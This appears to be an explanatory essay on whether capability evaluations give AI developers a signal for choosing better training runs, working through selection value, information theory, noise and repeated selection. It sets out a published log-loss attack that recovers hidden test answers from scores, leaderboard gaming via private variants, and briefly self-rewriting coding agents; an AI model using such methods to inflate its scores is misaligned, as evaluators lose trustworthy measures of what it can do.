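# Does Any Informative AI Capability Evaluation Give Developers a Signal They Can Optimise?

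## Why would a useful capability score also help developers?

A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do, as opposed to what it tends to do. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes the basic form, in which someone gives the system an input and applies a grading rule to its output. Safety researchers and regulators use the results to judge how capable the newest systems are, and AI companies use the same kind of results to decide which systems to keep. People who work on AI safety therefore disagree about whether anyone can measure a capability well without also helping developers increase it.

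Suppose a company has trained ten versions of a language model, all of similar size and cost, and can release only one. An outside evaluator who wants to know how close current AI has come to some worrying level of skill gives all ten the same 400 right-or-wrong questions and reports the scores. The evaluator learns roughly what the models can do, but the company can also use the scores to choose which version to release. It will probably release a better model than if it had chosen at random, even though the evaluator did nothing to improve any of the ten.

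Each version comes from a training run, which carries out a training recipe. The recipe is everything the developer fixes beforehand: the data, the network design, the training method and its settings. During a run the developer saves copies of the model at intervals, called checkpoints, so a single run can supply dozens of candidates. Developers can use results to decide which run, checkpoint or recipe to keep (run selection) and what to work on next (research-direction guidance).

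In *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), Microsoft's Code AI and VS Code teams describe how they selected a model that suggests edits to programmers as they type. The first version took 15 runs of supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers), 173 runs of reinforcement learning (training on graded attempts) and several times as many evaluation runs to choose among checkpoints. By late in that work, the teams were testing a checkpoint every 100 training steps on just 19 hand-picked cases. When one did well, they sometimes went back and tested nearby checkpoints at every tenth step. The checkpoints that passed went through four larger sets of tests, then trials by colleagues, then randomised trials with users. Fourteen candidates entered the randomised trials before the teams chose one.

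A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, which lets people compare many models on equal terms. A held-out test consists of questions kept out of training, so that a model cannot score well by memorising the answers. The two can overlap, as in FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 of the problems and can see their statements and solutions, except for a held-out set of 50.

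### The argument in steps

The case of the ten runs generalises as follows.

1. Runs that score higher on the test are, on average, more capable. (Assumption about the test.)
2. The developer learns the scores. (Assumption about access.)
3. The developer has several runs to choose from, and they differ in capability. (Assumption about its options.)
4. The developer wants this capability, and so keeps the run with the highest score. (Assumption about its aims.)
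5. The run it keeps therefore has a higher expected capability than a run picked at random. (Mathematics, given steps 1 to 4.)
6. Without the scores, the developer would have made a worse choice, because it did not already know which run was best. (Assumption about its knowledge.)
7. The scores therefore gave the developer an optimisation signal: information that let it make a choice that raises capability more than the choice it would otherwise have made. (True by definition, given step 6.)

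The gap in expected capability in step 5 is called the selection value of the scores. If *m*(*s*) is the average capability of runs that score *s*, step 1 amounts to assuming that *m* rises with *s*. When the ten runs are independent draws from one population, the top scorer's expected capability is *m* at the highest of the ten scores, and a random pick's is the average of *m* over all ten. The first is larger unless all ten scores tie, so the selection value is otherwise positive. The proof doesn't determine the size of the gain, which could be ten points of accuracy or a hundredth of a point.

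Step 1 requires slightly more than a correlation between score and capability, though people often state it that way. For example, scores up to 60% might track capability faithfully, while every run above 60% got there because some of the answers had leaked into its training data. The correlation could still be positive across many runs, but a developer who kept the top scorer would be keeping a run whose score was inflated by leaked answers.

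A developer can also raise a score without raising capability. Chatbot Arena is a public website that rates models by having visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that the site let a few companies test many unreleased variants in private and publish only the best result. They counted 27 such variants from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, which is the ten-run case with a real outside evaluator. They also entered two identical copies of one of their own models, which received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four rival models in between. Each rating carried an uncertainty of about 20 points either way, so the gap is unsurprising. A company that kept the 1069 copy would have ranked higher without having a more capable model. Some of any winner's lead is luck, but Step 5 still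 holds because it requires runs that really differ.

The argument doesn't require the developer to train on the test questions or even see them, since ten scores are enough. Some researchers who want a clean final test therefore avoid using its scores to choose a checkpoint. *PragReST* (2026), which presents a method for teaching models to grasp implied meaning, chose among checkpoints using a separate set of questions that shared no items with its four test benchmarks. The stated reason was that selection then "cannot leak signal" from the benchmarks. For AI agents that work through a computer's command line, *Credit Where It Matters* (2026) selects the checkpoint with the best success rate on validation tasks and uses scores on the public benchmark, Terminal-Bench, only for reporting. Both precautions would be pointless if a benchmark could influence a model only through its training data.

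### How safe are the assumptions?

The worry is serious because a good evaluator works hardest to ensure that higher-scoring models are more capable. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) studied how developers use benchmarks to choose a training recipe. A developer who cannot afford to train several large models trains small ones with different recipes, for instance on different data, and scales up the recipe behind the best of them. Heineman and colleagues compared 25 collections of training data. For each benchmark, they computed decision accuracy, the share of pairs of recipes that small models rank in the same order as larger ones. They defined signal as the gap between the best and worst models' scores, and noise as the variation in one model's score over its last few checkpoints, dividing each by the average score. The ratio of signal to noise predicted decision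 accuracy well, with a correlation of 0.79 across benchmarks, although neither measure did so by itself.

Developers and outside observers both want a benchmark that separates good models from bad ones. But decision accuracy compares scores on one benchmark with later scores on the same benchmark, so it doesn't show that the chosen recipe yields a more capable model in general. The Microsoft teams looked for a broader link, between their offline tests and what users did in trials. After they corrected for the number of comparisons, none of the associations they display met their threshold for statistical significance. This is weak evidence that the tests were uninformative, because most of those correlations rest on only 8 to 10 trials, the candidates had already passed earlier screening, and user behaviour depends on more than the model's skill. Still, a team with well over a hundred training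 runs could not show that its scores predicted the outcome it cared about.

A test can also separate some models well and others badly. If models answer about half of the same 400 questions correctly, the standard error of a score, the typical size of its chance error, is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 400), or 2.5 percentage points. Suppose that true accuracy, the share a model would get right on an endless supply of such questions, has a standard deviation of 10 points across the field's models but only 1 point among one developer's similar runs. If chance errors are independent, the test correctly orders two models that differ by 10 points more than 99 times in 100, but two runs that differ by 1 point only about 61 times in 100. The test is therefore more useful to outsiders, who mostly want to compare models across the field, than to a developer choosing between similar runs.

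It is easier to see when the other assumptions fail. An evaluator may keep the scores to itself. A developer with only one finished model cannot use the score to choose between runs, though the score may still affect what the developer works on next. Some developers may also not want the capability being tested. Anthropic recommends that capability tests start with a low pass rate, "giving teams a hill to climb", and most companies will want higher scores in coding or mathematics. But a company whose model scores high on knowledge of biological weapons has reasons to bring that score down. Finally, a developer with good tests of its own may already have known which run to keep. The outside scores then still have a positive selection value, measured against a random pick, but supply no optimisation signal.

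### The worry, and three claims inside it

This worry comes mostly from people on the safety side. Charlie Steiner raised it on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, in *Could someone who thinks capabilities benchmarks are safety work explain the basic idea to me?* He saw little use for such benchmarks in his own safety work, but thought someone building an AI to do machine-learning research would welcome "a benchmark that will tell you where you can improve".

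A commenter on *Numberwang* (eggsyntax and ncase, 2025), a post about a small test of whether language models can discover a hidden rule by experiment, put the argument more bluntly. The commenter called the project a capabilities game and added, "To the degree it's forecasting, it helps cause the thing it forecasts." The commenter was thinking of rivalry between teams, since a new benchmark gives them something to boast about, and boasting brings funding. This effect depends on what people choose to work on and fund, so it would exist even if nobody used a score to pick a checkpoint.

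The FrontierMath dispute came closer to the ten-run case. The LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* complained that contributors should have known their problems might serve capabilities work, and passed on a second-hand report that OpenAI used the problems for validation, meaning to check models during development. One commenter said that scoring a final model shows a company how far it has got, but "evaluating many small models and checkpoints helps you get further faster". Others quoted Nat McAleese of OpenAI, who wrote that FrontierMath data had not guided the development of o1 or o3 at all.

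One *Numberwang* author responded to the complaint about forecasting by saying, "I would distinguish between measuring capabilities and improving capabilities." The author granted that measurement can motivate improvement, but thought that refusing to measure would leave everyone without knowing what the models can do. The distinction is sound, because running a test doesn't change a model and somebody else has to improve it. But the numbered argument requires only that a developer act on the result, so the distinction settles who is responsible for a gain in capability but not whether the gain occurs.

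Much of the disagreement persists because three claims travel together under one heading:

- a result always carries some information that a developer can use;
- it carries enough to matter;
- publishing it does more harm than good.

The replies to Steiner show how easily people talk past each other on this question. One pointed out that the big AI companies already have internal benchmarks, so a public one informs society without giving the companies much of an advantage. Another said that capabilities are "not bottlenecked on benchmarks" and that more benchmarks would make no significant difference to progress. Both replies deny that the information matters much, but both could be right even if a benchmark always gives developers some information. A third commenter recalled an argument that one benchmark was of limited use for training because its tasks covered only a small part of the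 field. That may be right about training, but developers can still use a narrow test to rank ten runs.

The reply that readers seem to have found most persuasive, which concerned harm, was that any restriction on AI needs thresholds. Politicians who doubt that AI will be a big deal may accept a rule that takes effect only when a future test result crosses a line. Someone can believe this and also believe that every published score speeds developers up. Settling the question of harm would require weighing better policy against faster progress. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, has tried to do this in a rough cost-benefit estimate, and both sides do it in the dispute over the time-horizon chart of METR, an organisation that tests AI models. Whether an informative evaluation must help developers, and by how much, does not depend on the result.

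## How many bits does an evaluation result convey?

Information theory can measure on the same scale how much outsiders learn from the 400-question test about the field's models and how much a developer learns from it about its own similar runs. Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* treats the general problem of reproducing at one point a message selected at another, despite noise in between. In a capability evaluation, the model's true accuracy is the message, the score is the received signal, and chance errors are the noise.

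### From entropy to mutual information

Entropy measures how uncertain someone is about a quantity before observing it. If *X* takes each value *x* with probability *p*(*x*), its entropy in bits is

*H*(*X*) = −Σ *p*(*x*) log₂ *p*(*x*).

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, as does any yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. A coin that lands heads 99 times in 100 has an entropy of only 0.08 bits, because the outcome is hardly ever a surprise. If each of ten runs is equally likely to be the best, the identity of the best run has an entropy of log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits.

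Mutual information is the average number of bits by which learning one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

*I*(*X*; *Y*) = *H*(*X*) − *H*(*X* | *Y*).

Here *H*(*X* | *Y*) is the entropy of *X* that remains, on average, once *Y* is known. Mutual information stays the same when *X* and *Y* are swapped, so a result with a limited number of possible values cannot convey more about capability than its own entropy. For instance, a pass-or-fail verdict conveys at most 1 bit about anything.

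To apply this to a test score, suppose that true accuracy *A* follows a normal distribution with variance τ². The score is *S* = *A* + *E*, where the chance error *E* is independent of *A* and normal with variance σ². For continuous quantities an integral replaces the sum, and a normal quantity with variance *v* has entropy ½ log₂(2π*e* × *v*), *e* being the base of natural logarithms. The score has variance τ² + σ². For someone who already knows the true accuracy, only the error is uncertain, and its variance is σ². Subtracting the two entropies gives

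*I*(*A*; *S*) = ½ log₂(2π*e*(τ² + σ²)) − ½ log₂(2π*e* × σ²) = ½ log₂(1 + τ²/σ²).

The information therefore depends only on the ratio of true variance to error variance. For the 400-question test, the standard error is 2.5 points, so the error variance is 6.25. Across the field's models, the true variance is 10² = 100, so the ratio is 16 and the score conveys ½ log₂ 17, or about 2.0 bits. Among one developer's similar runs, the true variance is 1, so the ratio is 0.16 and the score conveys ½ log₂ 1.16, or about 0.11 bits.

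Seeing a model's score reduces an outsider's uncertainty about its accuracy from 10 points to 2.4, if the outsider previously knew only the spread of the field. A developer who already knew roughly how good its runs were has its uncertainty about each one reduced from 1 point to 0.93. If the developer doesn't know the general level of its runs, it also learns that from the scores, but this doesn't help it choose between the runs because the level is common to all of them. Ten scores with independent errors convey about 1.1 bits in total about how the ten runs differ, while identifying the best one with certainty would take 3.3 bits.

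The developer would learn more from a longer test, but it would need about 7,500 questions to get one bit about each run, and 40,000 to learn as much about its runs as the outsider learns about the field from 400. Bits measure how much uncertainty a score removes, while the capability gained by choosing among runs also depends on how many runs there are and how much they differ. The 0.11-bit figure assumes the developer has no test results of its own.

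### How large is the error in practice?

The 2.5 points come from the usual formula for right-or-wrong tests, which Miller (2024) recommends in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. Miller treats the questions as a random draw from a much larger imaginary pool, so the error includes the effect of chance on which questions the test contains. The formula assumes that the questions are independent, but in DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, a model that misreads one passage may miss several questions. When Miller accounted for this in results from Anthropic's models, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34.

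Understated standard errors seem to be common. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), a study by Messing found that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. If the same were true of the 400-question test, its real standard error would be between 4.2 and 6.3 points. The outsider would then learn between 0.9 and 1.4 bits instead of 2.0, and the developer would learn at most 0.04 bits.

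Developers often choose checkpoints using much smaller tests than this. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' account of training models by reinforcement learning, describes choosing them with 36 questions. Near 50% accuracy, a test of that size has a 95% confidence interval of about 16 points either way. When the team retested on 500 samples, the peak scores fell by 7 to 11 points, and the score gaps it had used to choose checkpoints were smaller than the noise. With the 1-point spread assumed above, 36 questions would convey about a hundredth of a bit per run. But the version that had looked best in its family was still the best on the larger test, so a noisy test can still identify the best candidate, particularly if it is well ahead of the rest.

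### Runs that answer the same questions

The figure of 0.11 bits is too pessimistic for the developer because it treats each run's error as independent. If all ten runs answer the same 400 questions and those questions happen to be hard, every score drops together and the ranking hardly changes. Miller shows that the error variance of the difference between two models' scores falls by 2/*n* times the covariance of their chances of success on each question. The more the two models' hard questions overlap, the more of the error cancels. The developer gets this benefit even if it sees only the total scores, though it needs the question-by-question results to calculate how much error has cancelled.

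Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured how giving two models the same questions affects the error in comparing them, using more than 100,000 pairs of models. For many tests, the standard error of the difference between two models' scores was about the same as the standard error of one model's score. If the two models' errors were independent, the standard error of the difference would be √2 times as large, so sharing the questions roughly halved the error variance of the comparison.

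If the true scores of two similar runs each have a standard deviation of 1 point, their true difference has a variance of 2. With separate questions for each run, the error variance would be 12.5 and the scores would convey 0.11 bits about the difference, as before. With shared questions, the error variance falls to about 6.25 and the scores convey ½ log₂ 1.32, or 0.20 bits. The chance of correctly ordering two runs that are 1 point apart rises from 61% to about 66%.

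The cancellation is incomplete because language models don't give the same answer every time. Wang separates data noise, the luck of which questions are on the test, from prediction noise, the luck of how the model answers a given question. Testing models on the same questions reduces only the data noise. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic language model, measured the variation in answers by running each test three times, changing only the random seed. Scores had an average standard deviation of 3.1 points on a test with 100 questions, and 0.2 points or less on several large tests. But repeated runs don't measure data noise, because the questions stay the same. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of software engineering tasks, therefore reports one interval for the choice of tasks and another for run-to-run variation, along with paired tests for differences between models.

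A developer can reduce prediction noise by averaging several answers to each question, which matters most when comparing closely related runs. Wang compared two training runs that started from the same checkpoint, using SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. The standard error from the questions was about a sixth of the standard error from the answers, so nearly all the noise was the kind that averaging removes. With one answer per question, the runs differed by 1.7 standard errors, which is weak evidence that one was better. Averaging the results over five consecutive checkpoints increased the difference to 3.5 standard errors.

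With the same one-to-six ratio, averaging 36 answers to each question on the 400-question test reduces the standard error of a difference from 2.5 points to about 0.6. The scores then convey roughly 1.4 bits about the difference between two similar runs, more than ten times the original figure, and rank runs that are 1 point apart correctly about 96 times in 100. The claim that developers learn little therefore depends heavily on how the evaluator runs the test.

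Outsiders gain less from these methods. An outsider who wants to know a model's level and has nothing to compare it with gets no benefit from shared questions. Extra answers to each question help somewhat, but they don't remove the error that comes from which questions were chosen. In Miller's example, where difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to trivial, unlimited extra answers remove at most two-thirds of the error variance, which would raise the outsider's 2.0 bits to about 2.8.

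The ratio in the developer's calculation comes from only one pair of runs on one benchmark, and collecting 36 answers to each of 400 questions requires 14,400 answers per run. The winner on a shared set of questions may also owe part of its lead to those particular questions, so *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) measures the chosen checkpoint on items that weren't used to choose it.

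### Information about the test itself

A score can also convey a great deal of information unrelated to capability. The clearest example is log-loss, which many machine-learning competitions use. An entrant submits a probability of "yes" for each yes-or-no question, and the scorer averages the negative logarithms of the probabilities that the entrant gave to the true answers. Aggarwal, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2021), in *Label Inference Attacks from Log-loss Scores*, proved that a single log-loss score with unlimited precision is enough to recover every hidden answer.

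In this method, the entrant assigns each question a different prime number *p* and submits *p*/(1 + *p*) as the probability that the answer is yes. Each question then contributes a factor to the product behind the score, which is *p*/(1 + *p*) if the true answer is yes and 1/(1 + *p*) if it is no. The entrant knows all the denominators and can multiply them out, leaving the product of the primes whose questions have the answer yes. Because every whole number has only one factorisation into primes, the entrant can factor this product to identify those questions.

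The paper's example has five questions, assigned the primes 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11, so the entrant submits 2/3, 3/4, 5/6, 7/8 and 11/12. Suppose the score is about 0.747. Undoing the logarithm and multiplying by the denominators (3 × 4 × 6 × 8 × 12 = 6,912) gives 165, which is 3 × 5 × 11. The answers to the second, third and fifth questions are therefore yes, and the other two are no.

With 400 questions whose answers are equally likely to be yes or no, such a score would convey 400 bits about the answers but nothing about any model's capability, since the entrant never trained a model. The entrant could then submit the correct answers and appear to have a perfect system.

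The number of printed digits limits how many answers a score can reveal. To single out one set of 400 answers, a score must be able to take 2⁴⁰⁰ different values, which requires 121 digits. In *On Primes, Log-Loss Scores and (No) Privacy*, Aggarwal, Xu and colleagues (2020) calculated that publishing log-loss together with AUC can reveal at most about seven answers for each digit of precision. AUC is a common measure of how well predictions separate the yes cases from the no cases. At three digits the limit is 19 answers. At the fifteen digits of ordinary computer arithmetic it is 99, so an entrant would need at least five submissions to recover all 400. The 2021 paper also proves that adding a bounded error to the scores doesn't rule out the attack in principle, although recovering every answer from one noisy score takes computation that grows exponentially with the number of questions.

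This attack requires an entrant who can choose the probabilities freely. An evaluator who runs the model and counts correct answers is less exposed to it, because a score out of 400 has only 401 possible values, however many decimals the evaluator prints. Rounding the percentage to a whole number also loses almost no information about capability, because the rounding error is small compared with the standard error of 2.5 points.

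Some finer scores do convey more about capability. Heineman and colleagues replaced right-or-wrong scoring with bits-per-byte, which measures how much probability a model gives to the correct answer, adjusted for the answer's length. Bits-per-byte is closely related to log-loss, but here the probabilities come from a real model. Averaged over 30 tasks, the signal-to-noise ratio rose from 10.0 to 31.5. The ranking of small models also better predicted the ranking of larger ones, agreeing on 83.7% of pairs instead of 77.0%. A model that gives the right answer a 45% chance is probably better than one that gives it 5%, but right-or-wrong scoring may mark both wrong.

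### What each kind of release can convey

An evaluator can release a pass/fail verdict, a percentage score, the result on each question, or full transcripts of the model's output. The table gives the maximum number of bits each format can convey and the information it conveys about one model's true accuracy. It assumes one answer per question and independent errors. For transcripts, it also assumes 10,000 characters per answer, at 8 bits per character.

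| What the evaluator releases | Upper limit | About accuracy, across the field | About accuracy, among similar runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail, with the bar at the group's average | 1 bit | 0.75 bits | 0.07 bits |
| Percentage correct | 8.6 bits | 2.0 bits | 0.11 bits |
| Result on each question | 400 bits | about 2.0 bits | about 0.11 bits |
| Full transcripts | 32 million bits | at least 2.0 bits | at least 0.11 bits |

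Each format contains everything in the rows above it, because a reader can grade the transcripts and count the grades. More detailed releases therefore can't contain less information about accuracy, but that information rises far more slowly than the upper limit.

The percentage score has 401 possible values, so it would convey the maximum of log₂ 401, or 8.6 bits, only if all of them were equally likely. Because models' scores cluster around the average, the actual entropy is about 7.4 bits. Only 2.0 of these bits are information about the model's true accuracy. The other 5.4 reflect luck, such as whether a model whose true accuracy would predict 200 correct answers gets 194 or 207.

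The question-by-question results can convey at most 400 bits, because each one is either right or wrong. A model's overall capability is much simpler. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes scores on many benchmarks using one capability number for each model and a difficulty and slope for each benchmark. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams, applies the same idea to individual questions. In its simplest version, the questions differ only in difficulty, and the total number correct contains all the information in the 400 results about the model's capability. For a given total, which questions the model got right depends on their difficulty and on luck.

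Doubling the number of questions doubles the upper limit on the bits the results can convey, but it adds at most half a bit about accuracy because it only halves the error variance. A real model's accuracy also varies by topic. Results on individual questions might show that a model is weak in geometry, which could help a developer decide what to work on even though it adds little to an estimate of overall accuracy.

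Transcripts can contain evidence of capability that grading discards. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested this on questions that had become too easy to separate the best models. The researchers kept only transcripts in which the model had answered correctly, so the scores were identical and carried no information. They had a language model compare these transcripts in pairs. They then used its judgements and the known capabilities of models from the previous six months to predict how well 16 newer models would do on harder questions. The squared error of the predictions was 5.3 times smaller than that of a baseline that gave every newer model the average capability of the older ones.

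If the errors were normally distributed, a reduction of that size would correspond to ½ log₂ 5.3, or about 1.2 bits. Some of that probably comes from recognising that newer models are generally better, which the baseline ignores. Even the full 1.2 bits is a tiny fraction of the millions of bits in the transcripts. Much of the evidence is also repeated. In mathematics and coding, the researchers could delete any third of every transcript without significantly worsening the predictions.

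In mathematics and science, the method also failed to beat the baseline in four of the ten periods tested, and judges calibrated on models from late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The comparisons were between separately released models, so it is uncertain how well transcripts would distinguish a developer's near-identical runs.

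## How much capability does choosing runs by score buy?

A score on the 400-question test gives a developer only about 0.11 bits of information about one of its similar runs. The developer cares more about how many points of true accuracy it gains by keeping the top-scoring run instead of a random one. That gain depends on the number of runs, how much their true accuracy varies, and how closely the scores track that variation.

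### What one choice is worth

Consider a test that makes no errors, and suppose that the true accuracies of *k* runs are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation τ. The best run's expected lead over the average is then *e*ₖ × τ, where *e*ₖ is the expected maximum of *k* draws from a standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. With two runs, the better one lies above the midpoint of the pair by half the gap between them. The gap between two standard normal draws averages 2/√π, or 1.13, so *e*₂ is 0.56. For any number of runs,

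*e*ₖ = ∫ *x* · *k* φ(*x*) Φ(*x*)ᵏ⁻¹ d*x*,

where φ(*x*) is the density of a single draw at *x*, and Φ(*x*)ᵏ⁻¹ is the chance that the other *k* − 1 draws all fall below *x*. The integral comes to 1.54 for ten runs and 2.51 for a hundred.

Real scores contain chance error. As before, let each score be the true accuracy plus an independent error with standard deviation σ. Scores then vary more than true accuracies do, with a standard deviation of √(τ² + σ²), so the top score leads the average score by *e*ₖ√(τ² + σ²). Only part of this lead is real. For normal quantities, the expected true lead is the lead in score multiplied by τ²/(τ² + σ²), which is the square of the correlation *r* between score and true accuracy. Multiplying the two expressions gives

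selection value = *e*ₖ × τ × *r*, where *r* = τ/√(τ² + σ²).

In the running example, τ is 1 point and σ is 2.5 points, so *r* is 1/√7.25, or 0.37. A developer that keeps the highest-scoring of ten runs gains 1.54 × 1 × 0.37, or about 0.6 points of true accuracy. That run's score will be about 4.1 points above the average, so a developer that treated the whole difference as true accuracy would overestimate its gain sevenfold. With 10,000 questions, σ falls to 0.5 points, *r* rises to 0.89, and the developer gains about 1.4 points.

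| Runs to choose from | Bits needed to name the best | Gain with a perfect test | Gain with 10,000 questions | Gain with 400 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.56 points | 0.50 points | 0.21 points |
| 10 | 3.3 | 1.54 points | 1.38 points | 0.57 points |
| 100 | 6.6 | 2.51 points | 2.24 points | 0.93 points |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 3.24 points | 2.90 points | 1.20 points |

Identifying the best of *k* equally promising runs takes log₂ *k* bits. Each tenfold increase in runs therefore adds 3.3 bits, but it improves accuracy by less than the previous one did. An extra run helps only if it beats the best so far. The hundredth run does that 1 time in 100, and usually by a small margin, because a normal distribution has few values far from its centre. Getting twice the gain that ten runs give would take nearly 600 runs.

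Information about each run also has diminishing returns. If a score conveys *I* bits about a run's true accuracy, then *r*² = 1 − 2⁻²ᴵ. At one bit per run, *r* is 0.87, and the developer gets 87% of the gain from a perfect test. At 0.11 bits, the developer still gets 37%, so removing about nine-tenths of the information removes little more than half of the gain. Even the 36-question test from the practitioners' account above, which conveys about a hundredth of a bit per run, would give a developer choosing among ten runs a gain of nearly 0.2 points.

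A developer can increase *r* without training anything. If all ten runs answer the same 400 questions and half the error variance cancels, as it typically did in Wang's comparisons, the gain rises from 0.57 to 0.76 points. If the noises have the same ratio as in Wang's example, averaging 36 answers to each question raises the gain to about 1.4 points, as much as 10,000 questions would.

The true spread matters even more, because it appears in the formula twice. When runs differ more, the best one is further above the average, and the test ranks them more reliably. If the ten runs had a spread of 2 points instead of 1, the gain on 400 questions would be 1.9 points, more than three times as large. Ten checkpoints from late in a single run may have a much smaller spread, since they share nearly all their training. A developer can widen the spread by comparing different training recipes.

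### Choosing training data with small models

Training data is one of the most important parts of a recipe. Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, tested how well results from small models predict which data will produce the best larger model. They trained 1,050 models, one for each combination of 25 collections of training data, 14 model sizes and three random seeds. A seed fixes a model's starting weights and the order of its training data. The largest models had about 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is small by commercial standards.

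For each pair of data collections, the researchers defined the winner as the one whose 1-billion-parameter models scored higher on ten multiple-choice benchmarks, averaged over the three seeds. They then checked whether much smaller models produced the same winner. Models with 150 million parameters did so for about 80% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

If the results are roughly normal, the 80% agreement can be converted into a correlation for the formula above. Two normal quantities with correlation *r* put a random pair in the same order with probability ½ + arcsin(*r*)/π, so 80% agreement implies a correlation of about 0.81. The expected maximum of 25 standard normal draws is 1.97. A developer who used small models to pick the best of 25 collections would then end up, on average, about 1.6 standard deviations above the average collection, compared with 1.97 if the small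 models predicted perfectly. This conversion is rough, partly because several of the 25 collections are mixtures or filtered versions of the same sources.

Choosing this way also takes little computing. Each model trained on 100 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, so the computing required grew with the square of model size. A 150-million-parameter model needed about 2% as much computing as a 1-billion-parameter one, and trying all 25 collections at the smaller size took little more than half the computing of one large run. Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight ways of extrapolating from several small sizes to the large one. For a given amount of computing, none led to better choices than ranking models of a single small size.

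How well the small models predicted the winner depended heavily on the benchmark. To predict which of two data collections is better, their scores must differ by more than the combined variation between repeat runs. This was easier on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, because repeat runs differed little, and on ARC Easy, a set of science questions, because the data collections' scores were far apart. On BoolQ, a yes-or-no reading test, even the 1-billion-parameter models did little better than chance at predicting the final ranking until late in their own training.

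Developers can gain from better measurement alone. Using the same 25 collections, Heineman and colleagues raised the correlation from 0.75 to 0.87 by switching to bits-per-byte scoring. By the same conversion, this increases the gain from picking the best of 25 by about 16%. In a separate test with models of 60 million parameters, averaging each model's score over its last few checkpoints raised agreement with the larger models from 68.9% to 71.3% of pairs.

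They also found that a smaller test can be better for choosing between data collections. Using only 16 of MMLU's subject areas, chosen for their high signal-to-noise ratios, ranked the collections more reliably than using the whole benchmark, raising agreement by 2.6 points. Some of the areas they left out contain faulty questions. An earlier audit had found 20 areas with errors in at least 5% of questions, and half of these were among the 20 areas with the lowest ratios.

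None of these improvements required another training run. An outside evaluator who cleans up a test or publishes a finer score can help every developer who uses the test choose better runs. But better agreement on a benchmark doesn't guarantee an equal gain in general ability.

### How much of the winner's lead is luck?

In the running example, *r*² is 0.14, so on average 14% of the winner's lead in score is real and 86% is luck. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, tried to measure this split across 2,047 datasets. The datasets are tables, and the task is to predict a yes-or-no label for each row using standard methods such as logistic regression and decision trees, not language models.

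Roth had 19 model configurations for each dataset. One procedure reported the best test score among several configurations, while a clean comparison estimated the performance of one picked at random. Roth measured performance by AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Choosing among five configurations raised the reported AUC by an average of 0.022, among ten by 0.040, and among all 19 by 0.044. The formula predicts flattening after ten, but it is sharper here because the configurations come from only three families of methods.

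These figures mix real gains with luck. To separate the two, Roth ran the same method with ten random seeds and reported the best result. If seeds never change how good a model truly is, the best seed's lead is all luck. Roth used that lead to estimate how much luck contributes when choosing among configurations, and counted the rest as real differences between them.

At the median dataset size of about 1,900 rows, this put luck's share at about 90%. At 10,000 rows it was 10%, and the remaining 0.035 or so came from configurations that really were better. The formula gives a similar pattern for the running example, where luck accounts for 86% of the winner's lead with 400 questions and 20% with 10,000.

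Roth acknowledges that the study did not check the assumption about seeds. In *DataDecide*, the scores of 1-billion-parameter models trained on the same data collection varied between seeds, with a standard deviation of up to 2 points on most tasks. Some of this variation may reflect real differences in quality between the models. If seeds also produce such differences in Roth's datasets, the method counts some real gains as luck.

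The best seed's lead from luck fell from 0.059 at 2,000 rows to 0.007 at 5,000. Chance error should shrink with the square root of the number of rows, so the lead should have fallen only to about 0.037. Part of the fall may come from comparing different datasets, since the number in the comparison dropped from 239 to 151 because many were too small to include.

Even if luck made up 90% of the winner's apparent gain, selection would still be useful, because the developer keeps the real 10%. With 400 questions, the formula puts that real gain at 0.57 points, more than a third of the gain from selecting with a perfect test. But the winner's score would greatly overstate its quality, so nobody should report it as an estimate of what the model can do.

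### Many rounds of selection

Developers rarely stop after one choice. Suppose a developer keeps the best of ten runs, trains ten new variants of the winner, keeps the best of those, and so on for ten rounds. If the new variants again have a true spread of 1 point, centred on their parent's accuracy, each round adds another 0.57 points. After 100 runs, the developer has gained 5.7 points, compared with 0.93 from choosing once among 100 runs.

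Animal breeders use the same formula to predict how much a herd improves per generation when only the best animals reproduce. Repeated selection works so well because each round starts again on the steep part of the curve, before the gains flatten. Choosing one of ten models, ten times in a row, uses up to 33 bits. That is enough to single out one of ten billion possible sequences of changes, although the developer trains only 100 models.

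This calculation makes favourable assumptions. Most changes to a good recipe might make it worse, and if the variants average half a point worse than their parent, each round gains only 0.07 points. The variation may also run out as the easy improvements disappear. If every round uses the same 400 questions, the developer will gradually select models that happen to suit those questions, so part of the apparent gain won't carry over to new questions.

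Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, tried repeated selection on coding agents. A coding agent consists of a language model and a program that gives it tools and instructions for working on software. The language model stayed fixed while the program changed. The name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical AI that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are infeasible in practice, so Zhang and colleagues used benchmark scores instead.

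The system began with one simple agent and ran for 80 iterations. In each, it picked a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. The parent examined the logs of its benchmark results, proposed an improvement and wrote it into a copy of its own code. The new agent then attempted ten tasks to check that it could still edit code, and 50 more if it passed. On SWE-bench Verified, it attempted 200 tasks in total only if it had solved more than 40% of the first 60 and ranked among the archive's top two.

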